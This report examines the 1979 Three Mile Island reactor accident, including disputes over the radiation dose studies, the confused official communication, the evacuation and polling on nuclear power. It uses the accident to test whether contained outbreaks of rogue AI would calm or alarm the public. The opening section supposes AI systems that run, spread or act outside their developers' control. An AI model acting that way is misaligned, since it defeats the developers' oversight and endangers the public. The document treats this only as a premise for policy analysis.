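# Three Mile Island and whether a contained AI outbreak could cause lasting alarm

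## What happened at Three Mile Island, and how much harm did it do?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, one of its two reactors lost cooling water and part of its fuel melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, ranks the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial reactors. It killed no one at the time, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that greater public fear and distrust followed, along with sweeping changes in regulation. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Nuclear Disasters*, a review of research on the three accidents, describes severe damage to the image of nuclear power as a safe source of energy.

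Three Mile Island looks like a counterexample to the inoculation hypothesis, the claim that small, contained outbreaks of rogue AI would make the public less alarmed about larger AI dangers. In such an outbreak, AI systems run, spread or act outside their developers' control. People who saw one end with little damage would expect the next to go the same way. At Three Mile Island, a technology plainly failed, but the accident was contained and did little measurable harm outside the site. If such accidents reassure people, Americans should have become calmer about nuclear power, but the opposite seems to have happened. The accident is a counterexample only if it really was close to harmless. If the radiation had sickened or killed large numbers of people, the alarm would have been an ordinary response to harm and would not count against the hypothesis.

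### The failure of Unit 2

Unit 2, the reactor that failed, was a pressurized-water reactor. In this type of reactor, the core is uranium fuel sealed in thin metal tubes, and it sits in a thick steel vessel full of water. Pumps move the water past the fuel, which heats it, and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate loop of water whose steam drives the turbine. High pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds steam above water, regulates the pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too high. A gas-tight containment building encloses the reactor as a further barrier to radioactive material that leaks from the fuel and pipes. After a shutdown stops the chain reaction, radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so it still needs cooling.

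The accident began at about 4 a.m. in the non-nuclear part of the plant, where a mechanical or electrical fault stopped the main pumps from sending water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure around the core rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

Cooling water was now escaping through the valve as steam, but the operators did not know it. The lamp on their panel indicated a closed valve because it showed the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The reactor vessel is always full in normal operation, so the designers had not given it a water-level gauge. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer and took a high level there to mean that water covered the core. But with the valve open at the top of the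 pressurizer, water and steam moved towards the opening, and the level stayed high while the vessel lost water.

Acting on that reading, the operators made matters worse. Emergency pumps were forcing cooling water into the system, and the pressurizer was nearly full. A completely full pressurizer can no longer regulate the pressure, so the operators cut back the emergency water. Meanwhile, the falling pressure had made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators turned those off. Both decisions made some sense given the instrument readings, but together they left the core with too little water and no pumps to circulate it. The water level in the vessel dropped, and the exposed fuel overheated. More than two hours after the valve failed, someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak.

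President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, a news report from the time, quotes the commission's view that the major cause was people and not equipment. The NRC gives equal weight to equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since the operators' main error was to trust a badly designed control panel.

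Engineers took years to find out how bad the damage was. Nobody entered the reactor building until July 1980. In 1982, a camera lowered into the vessel showed a cavity where the top of the core had been. Workers removed the vessel's head in July 1984, and only later inspections showed that about half of the core had melted and that some of the molten material had run down to the bottom of the vessel. The vessel and the containment building around it had both held. Americans in 1979 were therefore reacting to an accident that had damaged the reactor more than anyone yet knew. Unit 2 never ran again, and workers finished removing its fuel in January 1990.

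### Radiation beyond the site

Some radioactive gas escaped. Most of it was xenon, which is chemically inert, disperses in the air and does not build up in the body. A little was iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Official estimates put the release at several million curies of inert gases and fewer than 20 curies of iodine. A curie measures the rate of radioactive decay, which is a poor guide to harm. Critics think the total was far larger. TMIA's *Summary of Findings at Three Mile Island*, a digest by a local campaign group, cites an estimate of 40 million to 100 million curies by David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

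The quantity that matters for health is the dose, which is the radiation a person's body absorbs, weighted for its biological effect. American reports give doses in millirem, and 100 millirem equal one millisievert, the unit used elsewhere. Several teams have estimated doses from the accident. Hatch, Beyea and colleagues (1990), in *Cancer near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant*, cite the experts' range for people living nearby. Talbott, Youk and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term follow-up of the residents of the Three Mile Island accident area*, used dose estimates for each of 32,135 people within five miles, based on where they lived and their movements during the ten days after the accident. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, a review of how authorities prepared for and handled such events, gives a figure for the most exposed emergency worker.

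| Exposure | Dose in millirem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average, about 2 million people around the plant | about 1 | NRC |
| Average, people living near the plant | 10 to 25 | Hatch and colleagues |
| Average "likely" dose within five miles | about 10 | Talbott and colleagues |
| Highest dose at the site boundary | under 100 | NRC |
| Most exposed emergency worker | 4,000 | *A comparative assessment* |
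| One chest X-ray | about 6 | NRC |
| Natural background in the area, one year | 100 to 125 | NRC |

By these figures, a typical resident received less radiation than from a chest X-ray, and a person standing at the fence received less than from a year of natural background radiation. However, Talbott and colleagues used individual doses of up to 170 millirem, which is above the NRC's ceiling, and Hatch and colleagues note that monitoring equipment at the time was limited.

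Official reports predicted that the accident would cause at most one cancer death within 50 miles. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If two million people each receive one millirem, their collective dose is 2,000 person-rem. Radiation protection specialists conventionally assume about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem, however thinly the dose is spread, which gives one death.

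### The cancer studies

Many residents did not believe the official dose estimates. People near the plant reported reddened skin, hair loss, vomiting, a metallic taste and the deaths of pets and livestock, and a survey by residents found a cluster of cancer deaths. The Three Mile Island Public Health Fund, created by court order, asked epidemiologists at Columbia University to investigate.

The Columbia team, led by Maureen Hatch, studied the 159,684 people living within ten miles. They divided the area into 69 tracts, searched the records of all local and regional hospitals for 1975 to 1985, and found 5,493 cancers. They used a computer model of wind and terrain to estimate each tract's relative dose, and checked the model against readings from off-site radiation detectors. If the releases had caused cancer, rates should have risen most where the plume had passed. The team had picked leukemia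 and childhood cancers in advance as the most likely to increase with radiation, and found no link between dose and adult leukemia or childhood cancers as a group. Childhood leukemia was higher in the more exposed tracts, but that finding was based on four cases.

Two other cancers, however, were more common where accident doses were higher. The odds ratios were 2.0 for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and 1.75 for lung cancer (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference), according to the later summary by Talbott and colleagues. The Columbia team doubted that the accident was responsible. Both cancers were also associated with the plant's routine emissions, lung cancer was associated with natural background radiation as well, and the team had only an indirect way to allow for smoking.

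A companion paper, *Cancer rates after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* (Hatch, Wallenstein and colleagues, 1991), used distance from the plant as a stand-in for stress. Cancer rates after the accident were higher close to the plant, with an odds ratio of 1.2 after adjustment for the pattern before the accident. The rise appeared in 1982, lasted another year and then faded, and modeled radiation did not account for it. One explanation the paper offers is that worried people went to the doctor more often, so their cancers were found sooner. If so, alarm about the accident caused part of the recorded rise, which then seemed to justify the alarm.

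Wing, Richardson and colleagues (1997), in *A Reevaluation of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, reanalyzed the Columbia data and reached the opposite conclusion. *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* describes their method in more detail. They dropped 1975, when cases were undercounted, removed duplicate records from later years, and subtracted any geographic pattern that predated the accident. Then they measured how cancer rates changed with each unit on the Columbia team's dose scale, which ran from 0 to 1,665 and ranked the tracts without giving them absolute doses. After a two-year lag, the increase per unit was 0.020 percent for all cancers, 0.082 percent for lung cancer and 0.116 percent for leukemia. Over 1,000 units, the lung cancer estimate compounds to slightly more than a doubling. Across nine dose groups, observed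 lung cancers rose from 0.43 to 2.34 times the expected number.

Much of the persuasive force of these results came from comparing the two ends of the scale. The university's press release, *Study Suggests Three Mile Island Radiation May Have Injured People Living Near Reactor*, reported lung cancer and leukemia rates two to ten times higher downwind than upwind. But the tracts at the two ends had only 112 and 62 cancers of all kinds in 1981–85, so few of these can have been leukemias. The leukemia estimate, the largest of the three, has a standard error of 0.067. It differs significantly from zero at the 90 percent confidence level, which Wing's team used, but not at the more usual 95 percent.

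Wing's deeper objection was to the logic of the original study. *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities*, a later paper on research design that Wing co-wrote, puts the expected relative risk at the official doses below 1.0005. That would mean fewer than three extra cases even if all 5,493 cancers had come after the accident, too few for a study of this size to detect. So a team that accepted the official doses would have to attribute any association it found to something other than radiation. Wing and colleagues thought the doses should be open to question. They pointed to the residents' symptoms, which resemble those of acute radiation exposure, and to Russian chromosome tests on people who had reported such symptoms. Those tests suggested doses of 600 to 900 milligray, at least 600 times the official maximum. They also quoted a court order that restricted worst-case dose estimates and gave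 an analyst chosen by the industry's insurers a say in the dose work.

The Columbia researchers replied in the same issue of the journal. In Hatch, Susser and Beyea (1997), *Comments on "A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant"*, they say they thought large unmonitored releases were possible until data from the off-site detectors led them to rule those out, so they had not assumed low doses throughout. They also say the court put no limits on their exposure model. They add that the Russian tests covered 29 people with symptoms and appeared in an obscure publication, and that Wing's rerun of their original analysis matched their figures "within rounding error", so the disagreement was almost entirely about interpretation rather than results.

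They seem to be right on that last point, which narrows the dispute to whether some people received doses hundreds of times higher than those inferred from the detectors. The court order matters less than Wing suggests, because both teams used relative doses, and a cap on absolute estimates would not change how the tracts rank. The timing also weakens his case, since most cancers that radiation causes take 20 to 30 years to appear, and the increases in the data came within six. Wing and colleagues reply that high doses suppress the immune system and can raise cancer rates within a few years or even months, but this mechanism requires the high doses that are in dispute.

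Longer follow-up provides a better test. Soon after the accident, the Pennsylvania Department of Health interviewed over 93 percent of the people living within five miles, and a University of Pittsburgh team under Evelyn Talbott traced deaths among them through 1998. The team compared these deaths with the number expected from death rates in the three surrounding counties. On a scale where 100 is the expected number, cancer deaths were 103.7 for men and 99.8 for women, neither significantly different from 100. This comparison does not depend on dose estimates. If doses of the size Wing proposed had been common within five miles, cancer deaths should have risen noticeably over two decades.

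The Pittsburgh results leave some questions open. Deaths from all causes were higher than expected, at 108.0 for men and 116.7 for women, where 100 is the expected level. Heart disease accounted for most of the excess, but its risk was lower among people with larger doses. Lung cancer deaths among men were also higher than expected, but most of all in the group with the smallest doses, and the link to radiation disappeared once Talbott and colleagues adjusted for smoking, education and background radiation. Cancers of the blood and lymph system in men are harder to dismiss. Compared with men in the lowest dose group, the relative risks in the next three groups were 1.16, 2.54 and 2.45. The overall effect is of borderline statistical significance, the trend is not significant, and the team tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could account for the result.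 Talbott and colleagues write that they cannot definitively exclude certain dose-response relationships.

### How firmly "no deaths" can be said

No one disputes that the accident killed nobody at the time. The evidence can limit how many later cancers it might have caused, but cannot show that there were none. According to TMIA, a 1984 review by Jan Beyea, one of the Columbia researchers, found estimates of the collective dose within 50 miles ranging from 276 to 63,000 person-rem. At the conventional rate of risk, the highest estimate implies about 30 deaths over the lifetimes of some two million people. Several hundred thousand of those people will die of cancer anyway, so epidemiologists could not detect the additional deaths. The NRC once wrote in its backgrounder that the accident led to "no deaths or injuries". It now writes that the releases had no detectable health effects, which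 is more defensible.

The toll could be much larger only if people received the high doses that Wing argued for, and the detector readings and the Pittsburgh death rates make such doses unlikely for the population as a whole. This evidence does not settle what happened to a few dozen people who may have stood in a narrow plume, which is still disputed. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry indicating nearly 1,000 mSv exposures* accepts that gamma doses were no greater than a year's background but holds that the residents' accounts deserve an explanation. *A comparative assessment* reports more thyroid cancer than expected in the counties studied but no clear link to the accident, so that question also remains open. Three Mile Island is still a counterexample to the inoculation hypothesis despite these uncertainties. Even 30 delayed deaths could not have been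 detected in 1979, when the alarm took hold, though many residents did believe that the radiation had hurt them.

The clearest harm to health came from fear. Kemeny's commission concluded that mental stress was the accident's most important health effect, according to *Health Studies Find No Cancer Link to TMI*, a summary by the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The summary also describes a state health department study of women who were pregnant at the time. Those who took excessive medication to cope with the stress had more low-birth-weight babies, but the children had caught up five years later.

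## How did a damaged reactor become a five-day public crisis?

The Kemeny Commission counted fear as the accident's main health effect, and that fear came later than the damage. Much of the fuel had melted by the morning of Wednesday, March 28, while most people near the plant were going about an ordinary day. They began to leave in large numbers on Friday, when a pump was again moving water through the core. Walker (2004) thinks the residents had good cause for alarm. In *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but left him free to write, he says that conflicting information from the authorities and sometimes exaggerated news reports "whipsawed" them.

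### Wednesday and Thursday: reassurance

Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the utility that ran the plant, declared a general emergency at 7:24 on Wednesday morning, which meant that the event could have serious radiological consequences for the public. About an hour later, a Harrisburg pop station broke the story after its traffic reporter heard over citizens' band radio that emergency crews were mobilizing. The station's news director called the plant, was connected to the control room by accident, and learned only that the staff had a problem. Met Ed's communications manager then told him that "general emergency" was NRC red tape and that nobody outside the plant was in danger.

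Met Ed's first statements described a routine event in which a pump had malfunctioned and the reactor had shut down as designed. They said the reactor would be out of service for about a week. The company said it had recorded no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. Relying on the company, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters late that morning that everything was under control. At the same press conference, a state nuclear engineer said monitoring teams had already detected radioactivity beyond the site.

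Scranton met company managers in the afternoon and found that the plant had been venting radioactive steam for some time. He went back to the press at 4:30 and said the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". He still thought the public was safe, but the state had lost confidence in Met Ed in about nine hours, and he told reporters that the company had given the state and the press conflicting information.

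Accounts differ on how much Met Ed's managers understood that day. Some temperature readings from the core were high enough to show severe damage, but supervisors doubted the instruments. Just before 2 p.m. hydrogen burned inside the containment building, the pressure there jumped, and people in the control room heard a thud. Several of them attributed the pressure reading to an electrical fault. In 1981 an NRC inquiry concluded that managers had not deliberately withheld what they knew from the state, but staff of the House committee that oversaw the agency concluded that they had. Either way, residents in March 1979 could not rely on the company to tell them whether they were safe.

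Thursday was quieter. Met Ed's executives described a plant under control, and politicians came to visit. In the late afternoon, Governor Richard Thornburgh, who had been in office for ten weeks, said that he saw no cause for alarm and no reason for people, including pregnant women and small children, to change their routines. An NRC inspector who appeared with him went further and said that the danger was over for people off the site. Within hours, a sample of the reactor's cooling water showed far more radioactivity than the inspectors had expected, which meant that the fuel was badly damaged. An NRC inspector told the governor's office that night.

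### Friday: a misread number

On Friday morning, operators moved radioactive gas out of a tank to relieve pressure and keep water flowing to the core. They knew the pipes leaked and that some gas would escape. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem per hour 130 feet above the plant's vent stack. The gas there had barely begun to disperse, so the reading was a poor guide to exposure on the ground.

Staff at NRC headquarters in Maryland, meanwhile, wrongly believed that the tanks holding the plant's waste gas were full and would discharge continuously. One of them, Lake Barrett, had just estimated that such a discharge would also produce 1,200 millirem per hour at ground level off the site. At that rate, a person would receive about ten years of natural background radiation in an hour. Seconds later the helicopter crew's reading came in by telephone, with no mention of where they had taken it.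 Senior officials in the room took it as confirmation of Barrett's estimate and decided to recommend an evacuation.

An NRC official called Pennsylvania's emergency management agency and advised it to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. The agency alerted the counties, and the emergency director of Dauphin County, where the plant stands, said on the radio that an evacuation order might be coming. The state's radiation specialists called the plant, learned where the helicopter had been, and saw no reason for anyone to leave. The telephone lines were jammed, so one of them walked to the governor's office to say so.

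Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that an evacuation was unnecessary but that people downwind should stay indoors for a while. Thornburgh then broadcast advice that everyone within ten miles stay inside. Hendrie knew little more than Thornburgh did. In a tape-recorded discussion among the commissioners that morning, he compared the governor and himself to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

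In a second call, before noon, Hendrie apologized for his staff's mistaken recommendation. Thornburgh asked whether pregnant women and small children should still leave. Hendrie replied that if his wife were pregnant and he had small children in the area, he would get them out, because nobody knew what was going to happen. At about 12:30 Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave until further notice, and he closed 23 schools.

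The advice to leave rested on the experts' admission that they could not predict what the reactor would do, not on the misread number, which the NRC had already disowned. Thornburgh kept the advice in force until April 9, well after the danger had passed. The morning was bewildering for residents. In about three hours they had heard that they might have to evacuate, that they should stay indoors with the windows shut, that no evacuation was necessary, and that some of them should leave. A siren had also sounded in Harrisburg, and no one could explain why at the time. Less than a day earlier, the governor had told expectant mothers that they had nothing to worry about.

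Met Ed added to the confusion. Its vice president for generation, Jack Herbein, gave reporters a much lower radiation reading for the morning's release than the 1,200 millirem they had already heard about. When they pressed him, he said he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did.

### A single spokesman

President Carter responded by sending Harold Denton, who headed the NRC office that licensed reactors. Denton reached the plant on Friday afternoon with a team of engineers. He had taken part in the mistaken recommendation made in Maryland that morning, but few people outside the agency knew it, and he came across as calm and frank. Walker's book includes a photograph of students with a letter they had written to Denton.

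The White House arranged for Denton alone to speak about the condition of the reactor, for Thornburgh to speak about protecting the public, and for Met Ed to stop giving briefings. The arrangement took more than a day to have much effect. On Friday afternoon an NRC official in Maryland told reporters that a meltdown was possible, and that evening Denton and Thornburgh had to say that no catastrophe was imminent. On Saturday morning Herbein said at Met Ed's last press conference that the gas bubble inside the reactor had shrunk by two-thirds and that, in his opinion, the crisis was over. Denton, who thought the crisis would last until the reactor was cold, contradicted him within the hour.

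### Saturday: the hydrogen bubble

The bubble formed because of Wednesday's overheating. The metal tubes around the fuel got so hot that they reacted with steam, absorbing its oxygen and releasing hydrogen. About 1,000 cubic feet of gas had collected under the dome of the reactor vessel, above the core. Engineers first worried that lowering the pressure would make the bubble expand, push the water down and expose the fuel again. This was a real constraint on how they could cool the reactor.

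The second worry was an explosion. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and the bubble had contained very little. But intense radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, a process called radiolysis, and Hendrie asked whether enough oxygen might build up in the bubble to make it flammable. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, put the question to his staff and to outside laboratories. The early answers implied that the bubble would become flammable within days, at around 5 percent oxygen. An explosion might then break open the steel vessel, drop the core into the containment building and perhaps breach that building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public.

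On Saturday afternoon Hendrie told reporters in Maryland that the authorities might have to evacuate people as far as 20 miles from the plant, as a precaution, if engineers tried to force the bubble out. That area contained some 650,000 people and 13 hospitals, and the counties had only just begun to plan for evacuating it. At 8:23 that evening the Associated Press, citing officials at NRC headquarters, reported that the bubble could become explosive in as little as two days. Frightened people flooded the governor's office with calls. Late that night Denton, who also worked for the NRC, appeared with Thornburgh and denied the report, saying that there was no combustible mixture in the reactor and no near-term danger.

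### Sunday: a presidential visit and a quiet correction

The NRC's calculation had included the splitting of water by radiation but left out the reverse reaction, in which the fragments recombine. When the water contains enough dissolved hydrogen, they recombine almost as fast as they form. Operators of pressurized-water reactors keep hydrogen in the cooling water during normal operation for this reason, because free oxygen corrodes the metal. The large hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island kept more than enough hydrogen dissolved in the water, so any oxygen would have recombined before it could collect, and the bubble could not burn.

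Victor Stello, another of the NRC's engineers at the plant, made this argument and insisted that the calculations were wrong. Mattson had come up from Maryland on Sunday with figures indicating that the bubble was nearly flammable. The two men were still arguing in a hangar at the Harrisburg airport when Carter's helicopter was about to land, and Denton gave the president both opinions. Carter, who had trained in reactor engineering as a naval officer, then toured the plant's control room with his wife. Afterwards he told a crowd in nearby Middletown that the governor might still ask them to take further precautions, and that they should follow his instructions if he did.

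Carter's visit was reassuring, because a president was unlikely to enter a building that was about to explode. But he had gone in before his experts agreed, and he left open the possibility of a larger evacuation. Later that afternoon, further checks with reactor laboratories and manufacturers settled the argument in Stello's favor. Engineers had also been removing gas from the cooling water, and the bubble was shrinking quickly.

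Neither piece of news reached the public on Sunday. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC did not announce its miscalculation that day or tell Thornburgh about it. On Monday Denton reported that the bubble had shrunk dramatically. People could easily conclude that the engineers had prevented an explosion just in time, when there had never been a real threat of one.

### Who left, and why

The NRC commissioned the most detailed survey of the evacuation from Mountain West Research, which telephoned about 1,500 households in July and August 1979. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980), an internal NRC memorandum to Denton, summarizes the results. Some 144,000 people left, about 39 percent of residents within 15 miles of the plant. They traveled 100 miles on average, were away for five days, and mostly stayed with friends or relatives. Budnitz notes that other surveys produced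 somewhat larger totals.

The share of people who left fell with distance, but less than one would expect from the governor's advice. About 60 percent of people within five miles left, compared with 44 percent of those between five and ten miles away and 32 percent of those between ten and 15. Because far more people lived in the outer rings, most evacuees came from places the advice had never covered.

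Thornburgh's advice to leave covered roughly 3,500 pregnant women and small children, and about 40 people left for each of them. This ratio exaggerates the gap, since families would naturally leave together. But even if each person he advised to go had taken three relatives along, the total would have been only 14,000. The entire population within five miles was about 35,000, less than a quarter of the number who left. Geographers who studied the accident called this excess an "evacuation shadow", meaning the movement of people from outside the area that the authorities want to clear.

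Around nine in ten evacuating households told the survey's interviewers that they left because the situation seemed dangerous, and more than four in five cited confusing information. About three-quarters wanted to avoid a forced evacuation later, and three in five mentioned protecting their children. The interviews took place months afterward, when the official muddle had been widely reported, so people may have overstated how much confusion influenced them at the time. The wish to avoid a forced evacuation is more telling, because it was a sensible response to what officials were saying. Anyone who heard on Saturday that the order might cover 20 miles had reason to leave before the roads filled.

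*Investigating the knowledge and preparedness of proximal residents to a general-emergency event*, a study of people living near a South African nuclear plant, draws on earlier research to explain why evacuees at Three Mile Island went so much farther than officials thought necessary. The reasons it gives are fear of radiation and its long-term effects, misinformation about the hazard, and distrust of the authorities. It also states that most people tend to over-evacuate, including those outside the official zone. The NRC's survey does not support that for the population as a whole, because 61 percent of people within 15 miles of Three Mile Island stayed home.

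The cost of leaving was modest. Budnitz puts the average at $198 per evacuating household and the net economic loss within 15 miles at $9 million, including lost pay and business income. Agriculture and tourism suffered most, but the local economy soon recovered. The emergency services had a harder time because, although Met Ed had declared a general emergency at the plant, the public authorities never made a formal declaration. Officials were therefore unsure who was responsible for what while more than a third of nearby residents left.

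### The Kemeny Commission on information and stress

The commission found that neither Met Ed nor the NRC had a plan for informing the public in an accident. Officials were often confused or unaware of the facts, and the news reflected their confusion. Met Ed was slow to confirm bad news and lost its credibility within three days. Few reporters knew much about reactors, and some reported radiation figures without the units or location needed to interpret them.

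The commission did not, however, find the sensationalism it had expected. According to Power Magazine, it analyzed the first week's coverage by television networks, wire services and major newspapers, and found that 60 percent of the passages that were clearly either alarming or reassuring were reassuring. The share rose to 73 percent when the analysts excluded passages about poor information and general expressions of fear by local people, so a good part of the alarming material was about the confusion rather than the reactor. Power Magazine suggests that the coverage seemed more frightening than it was because frightened people pick up on negative information. The count also gives every passage equal weight, although one report that the reactor might explode by Monday can easily outweigh several reports of low radiation levels.

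The commission concluded that the accident caused acute but mostly short-lived distress among people living within 20 miles. Adults within five miles and parents of preschool children suffered most. Among teenagers, distress was highest in those who lived close to the plant, had preschool siblings, or had left with their families. This pattern closely matches the governor's advice, but it does not show that the advice caused the distress. The same families had the strongest reasons to worry about radiation anyway, and severe distress could itself have led a family to leave. Most residents' acute symptoms faded within weeks, but distrust of the authorities persisted. The plant's workers also showed high levels of distress, which lasted longer.

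The response on Wednesday gives a rough idea of how people might have reacted to a shorter accident. By that evening the public knew that the reactor had failed, that radioactive gas had escaped and that the utility had misled the state. Only a small minority of the eventual evacuees had left, so contradictory statements alone did not cause most of the evacuation. On Friday officials advised people to leave, and over the next two days the NRC described a danger that might still get much worse and that nobody could promise to control. The earlier contradictions probably made both the advice and the warnings more frightening, because residents no longer had a source they trusted to tell them when they were safe. An accident that ended before experts had time to disagree would not expose people to days of such warnings or to advice to leave their homes.

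## How much did public opinion change, and for how long?

The average evacuee was home after five days. It is harder to establish whether the rest of the country stayed alarmed, although pollsters asked about the accident often that spring. Robert Mitchell reviewed more than forty of their polls in 1980 for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and thought the accident had turned people only mildly against nuclear power. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, two sociologists who reviewed three decades of polls in 1994, saw the accident as the point where solid public support ended. The disagreement matters for the inoculation hypothesis because a fright that passes within months is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than one that lasts for decades.

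### The first ten months

From 1975 the Harris organization regularly asked Americans whether they favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants in the United States. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point soon afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, but it shrank again when the Kemeny Commission reported in late October, and opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn. Firebaugh's May 1980 research memorandum, *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, reports that by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, 50 percent to 38. That lead was about half what it had been before the accident, and opposition had grown by 7 points.

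Support for nuclear power dipped in the autumn after an official report on the accident, even though there had been no new accident. If renewed publicity about events seven months old was enough to end majority support, the public's calm in August was easily disturbed.

ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) lists poll results from the spring of 1979. Opposition was 42 percent on April 5, up from about 31 percent before the accident (calculated from Mitchell's figures). Over the next ten days opposition barely changed, but support fell from 52 to 44 percent and the share of people with no opinion rose from 6 to 13 percent. Many of the people who stopped supporting nuclear power in mid-April seem to have become unsure rather than opposed, and support was back at 52 percent by May 22.

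Harris also asked how safe nuclear plants were, and the answers hardly changed. In October 1978, 26 percent of Americans called the plants very safe, 38 percent somewhat safe and 28 percent not so safe. The week after the accident, the figures were 21, 46 and 30 percent. This is the poll result most favorable to the inoculation hypothesis, because people did not rate reactors as much more dangerous even though one had just been wrecked. But they were not reassured either. The share who thought the plants at least somewhat safe rose by 3 points, mainly because fewer people were undecided, while the share who thought them very safe fell by 5.

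In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent of people rejected the view that the accident was a freak occurrence. In the Washington, D.C., area, 20 percent thought a "much worse" accident was very likely, and another 32 percent thought it somewhat likely. Yet in a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70 percent believed that engineers could improve safety systems enough to prevent a repetition. Many Americans apparently believed both that worse accidents could happen and that engineers could prevent them, which would explain why they were worried but did not want to give up nuclear power.

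Mitchell gives two reasons why the response was mild. The first is that the accident was ambiguous. People who already supported nuclear power could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while people who already opposed it could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The second is that there were signs opinion had become more polarized. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of Americans who were neutral about the antinuclear movement fell from 44 to 35 percent. But nearly all of the measured gain went to sympathy for the movement, which rose by 4 points, while hostility rose by only half a point.

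His other reason is that opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found for the first time that a clear majority, 56 percent to 35, opposed a nuclear plant in their own community. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

Opinion changed mildly on average, but the change among women was large and persistent. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), which screened about 230 surveys conducted up to June 1981, found that women's opinions shifted against nuclear power much more sharply than men's. Two years after the accident, men had returned almost to their earlier views and women had not. Supporters of new plants still led by 5 to 10 points overall, with a strong majority of men in favor but more women against than for.

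### How two readings come out of the same polls

Rosa bases his view on a longer period. In his later article, *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he describes a public that strongly supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, became ambivalent after it, and turned firmly against it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Polls by ABC News and the *Washington Post* show the same general course, but with different timing.

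| Date | Favor more plants (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61 | 22 |
| April 5, 1979, a week after Three Mile Island | 52 | 42 |
| April 15, 1979 | 44 | 43 |
| May 1979 | 52 | 42 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 |
| April 1983 | 27 | 65 |
| January 1985 | 26 | 67 |
| April 30, 1986, four days after Chernobyl | 28 | 68 |
| May 19, 1986 | 19 | 78 |
| March 1990 | 22 | 76 |
| April 2001 | 37 | 59 |
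| June 2005 | 34 | 64 |
| July 2008 | 44 | 53 |
| April 2011, five weeks after Fukushima | 33 | 64 |

The accident's apparent effect depends on the starting point. Supporters of nuclear power led by 39 points in July 1976, by 26 just before the accident at Three Mile Island and by 12 in January 1980. Their lead shrank by 27 points from July 1976 and by 14 from just before the accident, so nearly half of the longer decline had already happened by then.

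The same problem affects figures on local plants. Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60 percent did in April 1979, nine days after the accident began. Most of this 15-point rise probably happened before the accident. Harris had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, and Rankin and colleagues report that acceptance of a nearby plant had been falling steadily since the early 1970s.

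Question wording matters at least as much. Mitchell compared twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, and found that the strength of the assurance could shift opposition by 40 points. Between 67 and 75 percent of people approved of halting new plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to more licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. These answers are compatible, because someone who wants safe reactors can support both a pause and licenses for plants that meet stricter rules.

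Americans who wanted stricter rules rarely wanted to abandon nuclear power. In May 1979 the Roper organization found that 50 percent favored closing existing plants until their systems had been reviewed and improved, but only 14 percent favored closing them all permanently. Fifty-seven percent opposed a ban on new plants. In 1980, voters similarly rejected restrictive ballot measures in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota, though they passed one in Oregon.

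Demand for caution also faded less than fear did. Gallup asked whether nuclear plants should cut back operations until stricter regulations were in place. The share who agreed rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent just after the accident, then fell to 55 percent in 1980. More than half of the rise remained about a year after the accident, though some of the rise may have predated it, since Gallup had not asked the question between 1976 and the accident.

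The two readings differ mainly because they cover different periods. Mitchell's analysis stops in January 1980, and Rankin and colleagues' stops in mid-1981. Supporters still led at both points, but by April 1983 opponents led by 38 points. Most of the public turn against nuclear power that Rosa describes came after the period Mitchell examined.

### The collapse of support between the accidents

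Support for new plants fell by 20 points between November 1980 and April 1983, a period with no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Some of the fall may be due to a change of pollster, since ABC News worked with Harris up to 1980 and with the *Washington Post* later. But other evidence also suggests a decline. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of survey data published in 1985, describes declining support and finds little reason for optimism about it. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which covers Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s.

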